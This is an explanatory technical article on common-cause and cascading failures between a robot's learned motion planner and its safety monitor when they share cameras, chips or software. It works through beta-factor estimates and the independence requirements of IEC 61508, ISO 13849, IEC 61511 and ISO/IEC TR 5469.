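# Common-cause failure when a robot's learned planner and its safety functions share sensors and computers

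## What a robot's planner and its safety functions can share

A common-cause failure is the failure of two or more parts of a system from one shared cause. A backup pump, for example, gives little protection if one flood can disable both it and the main pump. The entry *common cause failures* (2015) in Electropedia, the International Electrotechnical Commission's online vocabulary, defines them as failures of items "which would otherwise be considered independent of one another", and adds that they make redundancy less effective. The nuclear industry led the work on the subject, and Rausand and Lundteigen's lecture slides, *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, date the first guideline to a 1975 reactor safety study.

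In many robots, a learned planner, made up of one or more trained models, chooses the motion. Engineers do not rely on it for safety because they cannot show in advance how it will behave in every scene, so they add a second system to stop the robot before it hurts someone. If both systems use the same camera or run on the same chip, a single fault or misread scene can make both fail.

### An example robot

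One example is a robot with a wheeled base and an arm that fetches boxes in a warehouse where people also walk. Its mast carries a pair of stereo cameras, whose slightly different views give depth. The learned planner runs on one system-on-chip (SoC), which combines processors, a graphics processor, memory controllers and input/output. One industrial network carries commands from the SoC to the drives, the power electronics that feed the wheel and arm motors. Each drive has safe torque off (STO), a function that removes the energy a motor needs to produce torque.

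In the machinery standards ISO 13849 and ISO 12100, a safety function is a control function that reduces a machine's risk to an acceptable level, according to *SISTEMA Cookbook 6* from the German accident insurers' association DGUV. The most important one here stops the robot when a person comes too close. Its safety monitor watches the robot and its surroundings and commands the stop. Monitors can be very simple. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a mobile platform that compares its braking distance with the distance to any obstacle its laser detects. A channel is one complete path from sensor through logic to actuator that can carry out the function by itself, such as a laser scanner, its evaluation logic and the safe torque off (STO) input. A demand is a situation in which the function must act to prevent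 harm, such as a worker stepping out from behind a pallet into the robot's path.

Two scales grade how dependable a safety function must be. IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related electronics, has safety integrity levels (SIL) 1 to 4, and ISO 13849 has performance levels (PL) a to e. The designer determines the level the risk requires and then the level the design attains. For a function in frequent use, PL d and SIL 2 both correspond to between one dangerous failure per ten million hours and one per million hours.

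The planner normally steers round people by itself, so many demands on the monitor arise only after the planner has erred. In those cases harm needs two failures:

Pr(planner errs and monitor misses) = Pr(planner errs) × Pr(monitor misses | planner errs)

The last factor is the conditional miss probability, the chance that the monitor misses a person when the planner has erred. Suppose, for illustration, that the planner errs in one of every 1,000 encounters with a person and that the monitor, tested alone, also misses one person in 1,000. If the two are independent, they fail together once in a million encounters. If whatever misled the planner also misleads the monitor one time in ten, they fail together once in 10,000 encounters, a hundred times as often. Rausand and Lundteigen call this positive dependence. Testing the planner and the monitor separately would give the same results in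 both cases.

IEC 61508 defines common-cause failure for the separate channels of one multi-channel system. The learned planner is not one of these channels, so the definition does not strictly cover a planner and monitor that fail together. The mechanism is the same, though, and arguably worse, because a single cause both creates the need for a safety response and prevents that response.

### Common-cause and cascading failures

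Rausand and Lundteigen split a shared cause into a root cause and a coupling factor, the property that exposes several items to that root cause. If a forklift knocks the warehouse robot's mast and shifts the camera mount, the knock is the root cause and the shared mount is the coupling factor. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe a similar hypothetical case in *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence*. The shifted camera makes an obstacle appear farther from the planned path than it is. The planner picks a route with too little clearance, and a collision monitor that uses the same estimate may accept it. As the robot turns, the obstacle leaves the field of view, so no later image corrects the error. A proximity sensor on another mount could prevent a collision if it covers that spot and the robot can still stop in time.

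A cascading failure starts inside one element and makes another element fail. Suppose the planner meets a crowded aisle and its computations overload the SoC's memory. A monitor on the same SoC has to wait for its data and commands the stop too late, even though the camera works and the monitor's code has no error. *Jiao* (Yen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports a mild version, measured on an industrial arm with a one-millisecond control cycle. With perception software running on the same hardware, about 2% of cycles were off by more than 50 microseconds, and the worst was off by 321.5 microseconds. The arm lost timing margin but missed no cycles.

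Protection against cascading failures may do nothing to prevent common-cause failures. *ISO 26262 independence and related terms*, by the safety consultancy exida, stresses this distinction in the road-vehicle standard. The standard defines "freedom from interference" as the absence of cascading failures that would violate a safety goal, regardless of common-cause failures. A supplier could demonstrate complete freedom from interference between a planner and a monitor on one chip, and a smeared lens on their shared camera would still cause errors in both. Independence requires the absence of both types of failure, to the degree that the safety argument needs.

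The boundary between cascading and common-cause failures is not always sharp. If a voltage regulator fails and disables both the planner and the monitor, an engineer can describe this as two cascades from the regulator or as one common cause of two failures, and the remedy in both cases is a second regulator.

### Random faults, systematic faults and performance limits

Random hardware failures happen when parts break or wear out, as when a solder joint cracks. *Deployment Calculation and Analysis for a Fail-Operational Automotive Platform* (2014), following ISO 26262, describes them as unpredictable in time but subject to a probability distribution. Makers can therefore estimate their rate, and the hourly figures behind SIL and PL cover these failures. Duplicate parts help a good deal, as long as heat, vibration or a shared power supply does not make them fail together.

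Systematic faults are errors that people introduce into a system, such as a wrong specification, a software bug, a bad calibration file, or a maintenance mistake. A software bug is present in every copy of the software, and the same input triggers it in each one, so a second identical computer adds no protection against it. The standards deal with systematic faults mostly through rules for how engineers develop and check a system.

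With a performance limit, the system misreads the scene even though nothing has broken and the code does what its programmers intended. Ferreira and colleagues mention a pedestrian detector that was trained on summer images and then has to detect people in winter clothes, and a driving model whose fixed list of categories doesn't include the dog crossing the road. A neural network can give a wrong answer like this with high confidence. Yang and colleagues describe a robotaxi that dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street because its perception software misclassified the situation and the planner began to pull over when the car should have stayed where it was.

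Whether a backup sensor helps depends on the kind of failure. A spare camera can cover for one with a cracked sensor. Ferreira and colleagues note that backup sensors do not help with the winter clothes, because the spare delivers a good picture to a model that cannot interpret it. SIL and PL figures do not account for such misreadings.

### What one failure does at each shared point

The planner and the monitor can share any part of the path from the light in the aisle to the torque at the wheel. The table lists the points along that path on the example robot, with one possible failure at each.

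| Shared element | One failure there | Effect on planner and monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Light and scene | Low sun shines through a loading door | Both lose a worker in the glare |
| Lens and mount | A knock shifts the mount | Both place people at the wrong distance |
| Image sensor and pipeline | The pipeline repeats an old frame | The planner steers by a past scene, and the monitor measures distances in it |
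| Perception model | The model does not recognise a crouching worker | The planner routes the robot through the worker, and the monitor finds no reason to stop |
| Software library | A geometry routine returns wrong coordinates | Both compute the same wrong distance |
| Processor | The chip hangs | New motion commands and stop commands both cease |
| Memory | Heavy traffic saturates it | The planner slows down, and the stop comes late |
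| Clock | It runs at half speed | Both react late, and a 100-millisecond timeout lasts 200 |
| Power supply | The voltage dips | Both restart, or both compute wrongly for a moment |
| Network | A switch delays messages | Motion commands go stale, and the stop command queues behind them |
| Drive | The output stage keeps feeding the motor | Neither the planner's command nor an ordinary stop command changes the torque |

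A planner and its safety functions can also share software libraries, which are easy to overlook. *DFA failure initiators*, a checklist from the open-source vehicle software project Eclipse S-CORE, counts a library as a shared resource when both a feature and its safety mechanism use it.

Complete loss of a component is often the least dangerous failure. If the drives need a continuous enabling signal from the monitor, a dead chip or a cut cable removes that signal and the robot stops. Output that is wrong but plausible is harder to catch, and cameras produce a lot of it. In *RGB cameras failures and their effects in autonomous driving applications*, Ceccarelli and Secci (2020) went through a vehicle camera part by part (lens, body, colour filter, image sensor, image signal processor) and recorded whether each failure produces an altered image or none. Every lens failure they list, including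 dirt, condensation and a broken element, produces an altered image, except water on the lens, which they list as producing no image.

A frozen camera image can mislead a robot's planner and its safety monitor at the same time if both rely on it. In *Blackout vs. Freeze*, Suh, Han and colleagues (2026) gave black or frozen camera images to two vision-language-action models, which turn images and a worded instruction into arm motion. In simulation, the model GR00T drove a joint past its speed limit in 3.3% of episodes with the wrist camera black from the start, and in 82.0% with it frozen. For the first 20 steps after the wrist view froze, the commands almost matched those given under good images, but by steps 50 to 79 the two were unrelated. Throughout that time, a monitor fed the same frozen image would keep computing the last good distance unless it checked the image's age. Trials on a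 real arm confirmed that wrist-camera faults ruin the task, but did not consistently reproduce the drift towards the joint limits.

The planner and monitor may share an interpretation of the scene as well as the raw data. In *Safe-ROS*, Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis (2025) built an inspection robot for nuclear sites with a separate safety agent that stops it within 5 centimetres of an obstacle, and they formally verified the agent's decisions. The agent reads the same two-dimensional laser scan as the navigation software, and one program produces that scan from the laser's three-dimensional data. An error in that program would affect both the agent and the navigation software. The proof would still hold because it covers how the agent responds to a scan, not whether the scan is accurate.

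*How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?* (2026) tests language models that direct a humanoid. One depth camera measures the distance to the human for both the language model and the monitor that checks the model's compliance. According to the paper, the camera is not safety-rated and no safety rule depends on its accuracy. That is reasonable in a benchmark, but on a working robot, a rule such as "below one metre, at most 30% speed" would be only as reliable as the distance reading it uses.

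Channels with separate sensors can still share a cause of failure if they process their data in similar ways. *Robots for Kiwifruit Harvesting and Pollination* (2025) proposes an independent channel for each sensor on an orchard robot. It advises against one neural network for the lidar (a laser scanner that measures distances) because the network's algorithm resembles the one used for the stereo cameras.

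### Why designers share

The most obvious reasons to share hardware are cost, weight and power. Yen and colleagues describe the older practice of using small microcontrollers for the motors and a separate Linux computer for perception. They argue that as robots gain sensors and accelerators, this approach multiplies cost, wiring and potential points of failure. A robot with one computer has fewer connectors that can work loose than a robot with four, so sharing can reduce the number of faults, although each fault can affect more of the robot.

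The other main reason for sharing is richer perception. A laser scanner detects that something is near, which may be enough for a slow platform. Ferreira and colleagues contrast this case with emergency braking on a car, which should stop for a pedestrian but only slow a little for another vehicle. A laser signal alone is not enough to distinguish the two, and a car that stopped for everything would hardly be usable. In *LLM-Guided Safety Agent for Edge Robotics*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call conventional safety sensors "semantically blind" and list needless stops as one result. NVIDIA, which sells a platform that combines AI computing with safety hardware, gives the warehouse example of a forklift inside a trailer in *Inside NVIDIA Halos for Robotics* (2026). The forklift's onboard sensors register cargo and walls as obstacles, so it crawls or stops. Agility, the maker of the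 humanoid Digit, is building NVIDIA's platform into its human-detection system.

Protection on shared hardware can also be much better than none. In *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards*, Agarwal and Raghunathan (2026) tested a filter that corrects a learned policy's commands. Both ran on the same laptop processor, the filter on the CPU cores and the policy on the integrated GPU. A real robot arm touched the object it was meant to avoid in 3 of 16 episodes with the filter and 11 of 16 without. These results support using the filter as an aid, but they are far from what a safety function for people must achieve. When the filter's calculation has no solution, the policy's original command goes through unchanged.

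The need for richer perception is a reason to give the monitor a camera and a trained model, but not a reason for it to share the planner's camera, model or chip. Huang and colleagues themselves run camera-based person detection on two separate low-cost computers, so that one can keep protecting people while the other restarts, and aim at PL d. Only cost, weight, power and wiring favour putting the planner and monitor on the same parts, and even tight constraints leave room for some separate protection. *Fauna Sprout* (2026) describes a small humanoid with strict size and mass limits. Its designers still included time-of-flight obstacle sensors, which measure distance by the travel time of light, and system-level limits that stay in force when the application software fails.

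## Counting common-cause failures with the beta factor and the ISO 13849 score

A second safety channel adds cost, weight and wiring, and its value depends on how often it fails together with the first. Safety engineers usually quantify this with the beta factor (β), the fraction of a channel's failures assumed to affect the other channel too. Govardhan Rao (2026), in *Towards An Improved β-factor Estimation for Safety-Critical Railway Systems*, traces the model to Fleming, who introduced it in the nuclear industry in 1974. Fleming's example was a pair of diesel generators, only one of which had to work. Each failed about once in 1,000 hours, and in the American plant records 13.3% of those failures were common to both.

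### The model for two channels

Suppose the warehouse robot has two laser-scanner channels, either of which can stop it. Dangerous failures that self-tests do not detect occur in each channel at a rate λ. Such a failure stays hidden until someone tests the channel, which happens every T hours, or until a person steps in front of the robot. The beta-factor model splits λ into an independent part, (1 − β)λ, and a common-cause part, βλ, for failures that disable both channels at once.

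The probability that a single channel has failed by time t after its last test is about λt, as long as λt is small. This probability rises steadily from zero to λT, so its average is λT/2. That is the average probability of failure on demand, the chance that the function does not work when a demand comes at a random moment.

With two channels, the probability that separate failures have disabled both by time t is ((1 − β)λt)². The average of t² over the interval is T²/3, so these failures contribute ((1 − β)λT)²/3. (Multiplying the two channels' averages would give a quarter instead of a third. That is too low, because both channels are most likely to be down late in the interval.) Common-cause failures behave like one extra component on which both channels depend. It fails at the rate βλ and contributes βλT/2. Together:

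Average probability of failure on demand ≈ ((1 − β)λT)²/3 + βλT/2

The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations* (2024) gives the fuller formula from IEC 61508-6, which reduces to this one if detected failures and repair time are left out.

Take λ as one failure per million hours and T as one year, or 8,760 hours.

| Arrangement | Independent failures | Common-cause failures | Total | Gain over one channel |
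|---|---|---|---|---|
| One channel | | | 4.4 × 10⁻³ | |
| Two channels, β = 0 | 2.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 0 | 2.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 171 times |
| Two channels, β = 2% | 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 8.8 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 39 times |
| Two channels, β = 10% | 2.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 4.6 × 10⁻⁴ | 9.5 times |

Even a small β removes most of the benefit of the second channel. In this example, common causes account for half of the total at a β of about 0.6%. The gain from the second channel cannot exceed roughly 1/β, however reliable the channels are, so a β of 10% limits it to about ten. Testing more often, every six months, would cut the independent term to a quarter but the common-cause term only to a half.

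The 61508 Association's example, a pressure-protection system, shows the same pattern. Its two shutoff valves have a β of 10%, and common causes make up about nine-tenths of the pair's failure probability. The pair makes up most of the whole system's failure probability.

A warehouse robot meets people many times a day, so the standards grade its safety functions by dangerous failures per hour. The same reasoning gives a rate of about (1 − β)²λ²T + βλ for the two scanners. If β is estimated at 2%, the rate is 2.8 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, which is in the range for SIL 3. If the estimate for the same hardware is 10%, the rate is 1.07 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, just inside the range for SIL 2.

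### The checklist in IEC 61508-6

Designers cannot count common-cause failures on a robot that has not been built, so Annex D of IEC 61508-6, *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010), estimates β from a checklist. Govardhan Rao counts 37 questions in eight groups: separation, diversity, the complexity and maturity of the design, analysis and feedback of failure data, procedures, training, control of the environment, and environmental testing.

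Each "yes" earns points. The logic has one scale, and the sensors and final elements (the parts that act, such as valves or motor contactors) share another. For example, logic channels on separate circuit boards earn 4 points, and separate cabinets earn 3 more. Separate routes for all the signal cables earn 3 points on either scale. A table then converts the total into a β.

The points come in two parts, X and Y, so that the method can give credit for automatic self-tests. A shared cause doesn't always hit both channels at the same time. If a cooling fan stops, one scanner may overheat an hour before the other, and a self-test that runs every minute can stop the robot before the second scanner overheats. Annex D therefore has a second factor, β_D, for failures that the self-tests detect.

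In *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, a report from the Norwegian research institute SINTEF, Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015) say the checklist gives a β of 0.5% to 5% for logic and 1% to 10% for sensors and final elements. They find the checklist rather insensitive, because a designer usually has to improve several answers before β moves to the next value. Better separation of two channels may therefore leave β unchanged. They also find some questions too general to answer during design. The 61508 Association says many engineers skip the evaluation and use the most conservative values.

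### The ISO 13849-1 score

ISO 13849-1 uses a shorter list in its Annex F. The points below are from Festo's *Safety engineering guidelines*, and the examples apply them to the two scanner channels.

| Measure | Points | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Physical separation between signal paths | 15 | The scanners' cables run through different conduits |
| Diversity of technology, design or physical principle | 20 | One channel uses a laser and the other ultrasound |
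| Protection against over-voltage, over-pressure, over-current and the like | 15 | Both supply inputs have surge protection |
| Well-tried components, chosen with the surroundings in mind | 5 | The scanners have a long record in dusty warehouses |
| Use of a failure mode and effect analysis in the design | 5 | The analysis finds a shared connector, and the designer removes it |
| Training of designers and maintainers in common-cause failures | 5 | Technicians know not to copy one scanner's settings blindly to the other |
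| Check of electromagnetic immunity | 25 | Interference from the motor drives upsets neither channel |
| Immunity to temperature, shock, vibration, humidity and similar influences | 10 | Both channels keep working in a cold store |
| Total | 100 | |

The pass mark is 65 points. Each measure earns all its points if it is fully met and none otherwise. Festo does not state which edition of the standard its table follows, so a designer working to the 2023 edition should check the points against that edition.

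A design with no diversity can still pass, since the other measures add up to 80. Without separation as well, the total is 65, the minimum needed to pass. Two identical scanners with their cables in one conduit can therefore meet the requirement if every other measure is in place, but untrained technicians would bring the score down to 60, which fails. A design with both diversity and separation would pass with 75 even if nobody had checked its electromagnetic immunity.

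Some designers do use diversity for the most demanding functions. *Functional safety of machine controls* (Hauke, Schaefer and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a paper-cutting guillotine whose PL e controls use two different kinds of logic side by side.

ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2026), the technical report ISO/TR 13849-3, notes that the simplified procedure in the 2023 edition fixes β at 2%. A design with 65 points therefore gets the same β as one with 100. The procedure also fixes the period of use at 20 years, since regular proof tests like the yearly one above are unusual for machinery. ISO/TR 13849-3 gives formulas that accept other values for β and the period of use. It also notes that common causes matter for a single channel with a separate test channel, because one event can disable both the channel and the test that should have revealed the failure.

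### What field data show

Both methods rest on engineering judgement. Hauge and colleagues compared such judgements with operating experience. Working with the people who ran the equipment, they reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six Norwegian oil and gas installations and looked for dangerous failures that automatic checks had missed. They then identified the events in which several similar components failed from the same cause at about the same time.

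| Equipment | Undetected dangerous failures | Of these, in common-cause events | Suggested β | β in SINTEF's 2013 handbook |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown valves | 279 | 68 | 12% | 5% |
| Blowdown valves | 73 | 17 | 12% | 5% |
| Fire dampers | 44 | 23 | 20% | 5% |
| Pressure safety valves | 148 | 32 | 11% | 5% |
| Gas detectors | 74 | 20 | 15% | 7% |
| Fire detectors | 65 | 19 | 15% | 7% |
| Process transmitters | 112 | 32 | 15% | 6% |

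Every suggested value is above 10%, the highest value the IEC checklist can give for sensors and final elements. At a β of 15%, the pair of channels in the worked example would have a failure probability of 6.8 × 10⁻⁴, six times the probability at ISO's 2%.

These values are uncertain. Among the level transmitters, for example, 13 of 54 failures occurred in just three common-cause events, which disabled nine, two and two transmitters. Dividing 13 by 54 gives a β of 24%, and much of that comes from the single event that disabled nine. Counting each event as if it had disabled only two transmitters gives 13%, and a third method, which assumes that the transmitters stand in groups of nine, gives 18%. Many of the components were also not redundant with one another. Two similar valves on different pipes counted as a common-cause event if they failed together, which tends to overstate β for a truly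 redundant pair. The suggested values allow for some of this and are roughly half the raw share or less.

The results also varied widely between installations, and the study has no figures for logic units, so it can't be used to check the checklist's range of 0.5% to 5% for computers. Its results for offshore gas detectors may not apply to a robot's laser scanner either. Still, the data are a good reason to distrust a low β based only on a checklist.

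Govardhan Rao reports the opposite complaint from industry. The train maker Alstom finds the checklist's values too high and says they force it to add safety measures that the actual risk may not justify. The thesis does not settle the matter because its sample includes only common-cause events, which can show their causes but not their share of all failures.

Of 30 events in Alstom's records from 2020 to 2024, 63% had operational causes, such as poor documentation, missed inspections and gaps in training. Yet operational measures carry only 20% of the checklist's weight, against 52% for design. A system with no defences against operational causes could still get a β of 1% for its logic and 2% for its sensors. On a robot, for example, a technician might use the same wrong instructions to calibrate two well-separated sensors.

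Govardhan Rao proposes a longer checklist of 70 questions. It would also cap β according to the company's safety culture, from 10% for a strong culture to 30% for a poor one. That would bring the possible values closer to SINTEF's, but the scores would still come from judgement.

### Alternatives to a single β

In the basic model, a common cause disables every channel. That is the only possibility with two channels, but with four, a common cause may disable only two or three. The model also makes a third channel look almost useless. In the worked example with a β of 10%, a third scanner would lower the failure probability only from 4.6 × 10⁻⁴ to 4.4 × 10⁻⁴.

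Other models use more parameters. The alpha-factor model estimates what fraction of failure events involve one component, two, three and so on. Multiple-beta models adjust β for the number of channels and how many of them must work. IEC 61508-6 has a simple correction of this kind, and the 61508 Association multiplies β by 1.5 when two of three sensors must agree. Govardhan Rao found 20 variants of the beta-factor model in the literature. These variants matter little for a robot with two channels, where the hard part is finding a believable value for β.

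### What the numbers leave out

All these methods concern hardware faults in redundant safety channels. Annex D in the first edition of IEC's Part 6 (2000) is titled "A methodology for quantifying the effect of hardware-related common cause failures". ISO's technical report likewise limits its calculation to random hardware failures and leaves systematic failures to the standard's other requirements. Some checklist questions concern design and maintenance mistakes, but the resulting β is still a fraction of the hardware failure rate.

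A software error has no comparable failure rate, since it does nothing until a particular input arrives. Some nuclear researchers nevertheless estimate a β for software. *Quantitative Evaluation of Common Cause Failures in High Safety-significant Safety-related Digital Instrumentation* (2022) models software failures in reactor control systems by grading a set of factors from A to E. The worst grade on every factor gives a β of 30%. This method makes the judgement more orderly, but it does not measure how often two programs fail together.

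The model describes misread scenes even less well. A scanner with a hidden fault stays faulty until the next test, which is why T appears in the formula. A camera system that does not recognise a crouching worker may work correctly before and after, and a yearly test of its hardware would find nothing wrong. How often it fails depends on how often workers crouch in front of the robot, and hours of operation are a poor measure of that.

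Nothing in the ISO score supports using β as the conditional miss probability, although the two resemble each other. The score counts measures such as separate cables and surge protection, which don't affect whether two systems recognise a crouching worker. In the earlier illustration, the conditional miss probability was one in ten, and both systems failed once in 10,000 encounters. Replacing one in ten with ISO's 2% would lower the calculated rate to once in 50,000 without any evidence that the systems detect people better.

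The diversity item could mislead in the same way. Festo's examples of diversity include components from different manufacturers, so a designer might claim 20 points for using two perception models from different companies. Those models may still make many of the same mistakes, and the only way to find out how many is to test both models on the same scenes.

### Edition 3 of IEC 61508

IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), the committee draft of Part 2 for the third edition of IEC 61508, adds an Annex E on common-cause failures. The annex is normative, so compliance with the standard requires it, whereas Annex D in Part 6 is informative and only gives guidance. Annex E covers how common-cause failures spread through an architecture and how to analyse them, and it includes an open-ended list of initiators, the events or conditions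 that can trigger them. A designer who has to work through initiators one by one may find a shared camera mount or clock that a total score would not reveal. The draft also retains the view that nobody can, in general, quantify the probability of systematic failures.

The rules for semiconductors, including the old Annex E, move to a new Part 2-1. In documents based on the 2010 edition, "Annex E of Part 2" therefore refers to chip design, not the new common-cause analysis. According to IEC's catalogue entry for the 2026 edition of Part 2, voting on the final proof closed on 13 November 2026. In mid-November the entry still listed that edition as in development and the 2010 edition as the published version.

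## The independence that safety standards require between planner and monitor

IEC 61508 lets a robot maker leave the learned planner outside the standard if the safety monitor is sufficiently independent of the planner and provides the required safety level by itself. If the two share an element, the maker must build that element to the monitor's safety level too.

### The clause in IEC 61508

Clause 7.4.2.3 of Part 2 covers systems that carry out both safety and non-safety functions. The designer must treat all the hardware and software in such a system as safety-related unless they can show that the two kinds of function are sufficiently independent. This means that a failure of a non-safety function does not cause a dangerous failure of a safety function. A note adds that the probability of a dependent failure has to be low compared with the target for the highest SIL involved. The clause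 also recommends separating the functions wherever practicable.

*Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (Morikawa and Matsubara, 2020) applies the clause to trained models. The designer uses a failure mode and effect analysis to find common-cause and cascading failures between the model and its monitor, and removes their causes. The model then counts as not safety-related, and the monitor takes on the SIL that the model would have needed. If the warehouse robot needs SIL 2 to avoid hitting people, its monitor has to reach SIL 2 however good the planner is.

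This reading is broader than the clause's own explanation, which describes only cascading failures and so excludes a smeared lens on a shared camera. The note's term "dependent failure" includes that case.

A component shared by the planner and the monitor has to meet the monitor's safety level because the safety function cannot work without it. If the monitor uses the planner's stereo cameras, the cameras, their mount, the driver software and the depth calculation are all part of the safety function. The hardware needs a low rate of dangerous failures, and the designer needs evidence of how the suppliers developed and checked both the hardware and the software.

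Suppose a shared SoC fails once per 100,000 hours in a way that disables the monitor while the wheels keep turning. SIL 2 allows at most one dangerous failure per million hours, so the SoC alone fails at ten times the allowed rate. The designer can choose a better chip or add an outside device that detects the failure and stops the robot. Networks often use the second approach, known as a black channel. The safety devices at each end check every message, so the network between them can be ordinary.

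Part 1 of the standard also limits the reliability a designer can claim for the planner. If a control system is not designated as safety-related, the designer may not claim a rate below one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours. Lundteigen (2026), in *Functional safety*, adds that if safety depends on control functions that run continuously in normal operation, those functions fall within the scope of functional safety. The planner is therefore safety-related if the robot is safe only because the planner usually steers round people.

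### The process industry's rule

IEC 61511 applies the same idea to refineries and chemical plants, where one system controls the process and a second shuts it down when something goes wrong. If the control system is not built to the standard, clause 11.2 of Part 1 requires it to be separate and independent enough not to compromise the safety system.

Under the clause, a device in a safety function also should not serve ordinary control if its failure would upset the control and so create a demand on that function, unless an analysis confirms that the overall risk is acceptable. For example, if both systems share a tank's level sensor and it sticks at a low reading, the control system keeps filling the tank and the safety system does not close the valve. A camera shared by a robot's planner and monitor can cause the same kind of failure.

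The 61508 Association's *Integrated and Separate?* (2017) describes four arrangements of the controllers. The right-hand column gives a rough equivalent on a robot.

| Arrangement | In a process plant | On a robot |
|---|---|---|
| Air-gapped | Separate controllers, networks and engineering tools, often from different suppliers | A laser scanner and safety controller wired directly to safe torque off (STO) |
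| Interfaced | The same, plus a simple data link | The safety controller also tells the planner when it has stopped the robot |
| Integrated | Separate controllers on a common network, sometimes with one engineering workstation | A separate safety controller on the robot's main network |
| Common | Control and safety functions in one controller | The planner and monitor on one SoC |

The Association says that all four types have third-party certification to IEC 61508, although there were still few common controllers in 2017. It finds independence harder to demonstrate for common controllers because their control and safety code may run on the same processor.

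The Association's reasons for separation go beyond hardware faults. Plants change their control systems far more often than their safety systems, and separation keeps those changes away from the safety system. It also reduces the analysis engineers must do and makes the safety system easier to assess and to protect from cyberattack. Different teams usually design the two systems when they come from separate suppliers, but the same person may program and maintain both when the system is integrated or common. The Association therefore recommends separate teams, documents and test procedures in those cases. A robot company whose perception team writes both the planner and the monitor faces the same problem, even if it puts them on separate computers.

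### ISO 10218-1 and the robot's own safety functions

*Machine safety* (Lundteigen, 2026) describes three types of machinery standards. Type A standards cover general principles, type B standards cover single aspects such as functional safety, and type C standards each cover one kind of machine. ISO 13849 is type B, and ISO 10218-1 is the type C standard for industrial robots.

The 2011 edition of ISO 10218-1 set performance level (PL) d with a category 3 structure as the default for safety functions, unless the risk assessment justified something else. The 2025 edition sorts robots into classes with different functional safety requirements. Designers therefore need to look up the level and category for each function in their class of robot, since the old default may not apply.

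Category 3 requires that no single fault cause the loss of the safety function. A monitor with two processors and one camera doesn't meet this requirement if a camera fault can go undetected. Two cameras could meet it, even if the planner also uses both. The category concerns faults within the safety function, so a category 3 monitor may still misread the same scenes as the planner.

European law is less specific about structure. According to Lundteigen, the Machinery Directive requires that a failure of control devices or software not lead to a hazardous situation. A new Machinery Regulation replaces the directive on 20 January 2027 and adds rules on autonomous machines and the safe use of AI.

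### The planner's error is the demand

The calculation for two redundant channels assumes that demands come from outside. A person steps in front of the robot, and harm follows only if both channels have already failed unnoticed. With a planner and a monitor, the planner's error is itself the demand, so:

Accident rate = demand rate × conditional miss probability

The demand rate here is how often the planner makes an error that would injure someone if the monitor did nothing. In this example, the planner makes one such error per 1,000 hours, and the monitor misses one in 1,000 of all the people it encounters. If the monitor is no more likely to miss someone when the planner has erred, the accident rate is 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one per million hours.

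If the monitor instead misses one in five of the people the planner missed, perhaps because both are poor at detecting crouching workers, the rate becomes 1/1,000 × 1/5, or one accident per 5,000 hours. That is 200 times as many accidents, and a robot that runs day and night reaches 5,000 hours in about seven months.

Ordinary tests of the monitor would hardly reveal the misses it shares with the planner. If the robot meets ten people an hour, it has 100,000 encounters in 10,000 hours. In that time, the monitor misses about 100 people and the planner about ten, including two that both miss. Without those two, the monitor's total would fall only from about 100 misses to 98.

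The designer has to test the monitor on scenes in which the planner erred, and these are rare. To show with 95% confidence that the monitor has less than a one in 1,000 chance of missing a planner error, the designer would need to see it catch about 3,000 errors in a row. At one error per 1,000 hours, that takes three million hours of operation. Simulation can produce errors much faster, but the result is useful only if the simulated scenes cause both systems to fail in the way real ones do.

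The beta factor doesn't help here because the usual model gives both channels the same failure rate, and it is unclear which rate to use for a planner and a monitor. A beta factor of 2% gives one accident per 50,000 hours if applied to the planner's errors (one per 1,000 hours), but one per 50 million hours if applied to the monitor's hardware failures (one per million hours).

The monitor's SIL isn't enough to answer the question either. Hardware that barely meets SIL 2 fails dangerously about once in a million hours, while misread scenes in the example cause 200 accidents in the same period.

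A better planner would also reduce accidents, because it would place fewer demands on the monitor. If the monitor misses one demand in five, the planner could err only once in 200,000 hours to return the accident rate to one per million hours. For a system developed outside the standard, Part 1 allows no claim better than one failure per 100,000 hours. The designer must therefore lower the conditional miss probability or develop the planner as a safety-related system.

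The formula leaves out accidents in which the planner made no error, such as when someone runs into the robot's path too late for the planner to react. Such events place further demands on the monitor, with their own rate and miss probability, and the designer adds their contribution to the total.

### How ISO/IEC TR 5469 classifies AI

ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence* (2024), classifies AI by how a system uses it and by how well existing safety methods fit the technology. The table lists the usage levels with robot examples.

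| Level | Use of AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | In the safety system, where it can make automated decisions | A trained person detector triggers the stop |
| A2 | In the safety system, without automated decisions | A model warns technicians of a dirty lens |
| B1 | Only in development, for a function that can make automated decisions | An AI tool writes part of the stop logic |
| B2 | Only in development, with no automated decisions | An AI tool suggests test cases |
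| C | Outside the safety function, with a possible indirect effect on it | The planner's errors create demands on the monitor |
| D | Outside the safety function, with no effect on it | An isolated program sorts the day's orders |

ISO/IEC's example of level C is AI that raises or lowers the demand rate on a safety system, as a learned planner does. For level D, it mentions separation by a sandbox or a hypervisor, which is software that divides one computer into isolated virtual machines. Level C fits a learned planner better, even if a supplier puts it behind a hypervisor and calls it level D. The hypervisor can stop the planner from disturbing the monitor's software, but it doesn't change how often the planner drives the robot towards people.

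According to a note in the report, level C includes AI that provides additional risk reduction and whose failure is not critical to keeping the risk acceptable. The planner in the example would probably not qualify on that basis, because the monitor misses one in five of the planner's errors, so the risk depends heavily on how often the planner errs.

The other axis has three technology classes. Developers can build and review class I technology under existing functional safety standards. Those standards are not enough for class II, but additional methods can show that the technology has the required properties. No known methods can show this for class III. A large neural network that turns camera images into motion is probably class III today.

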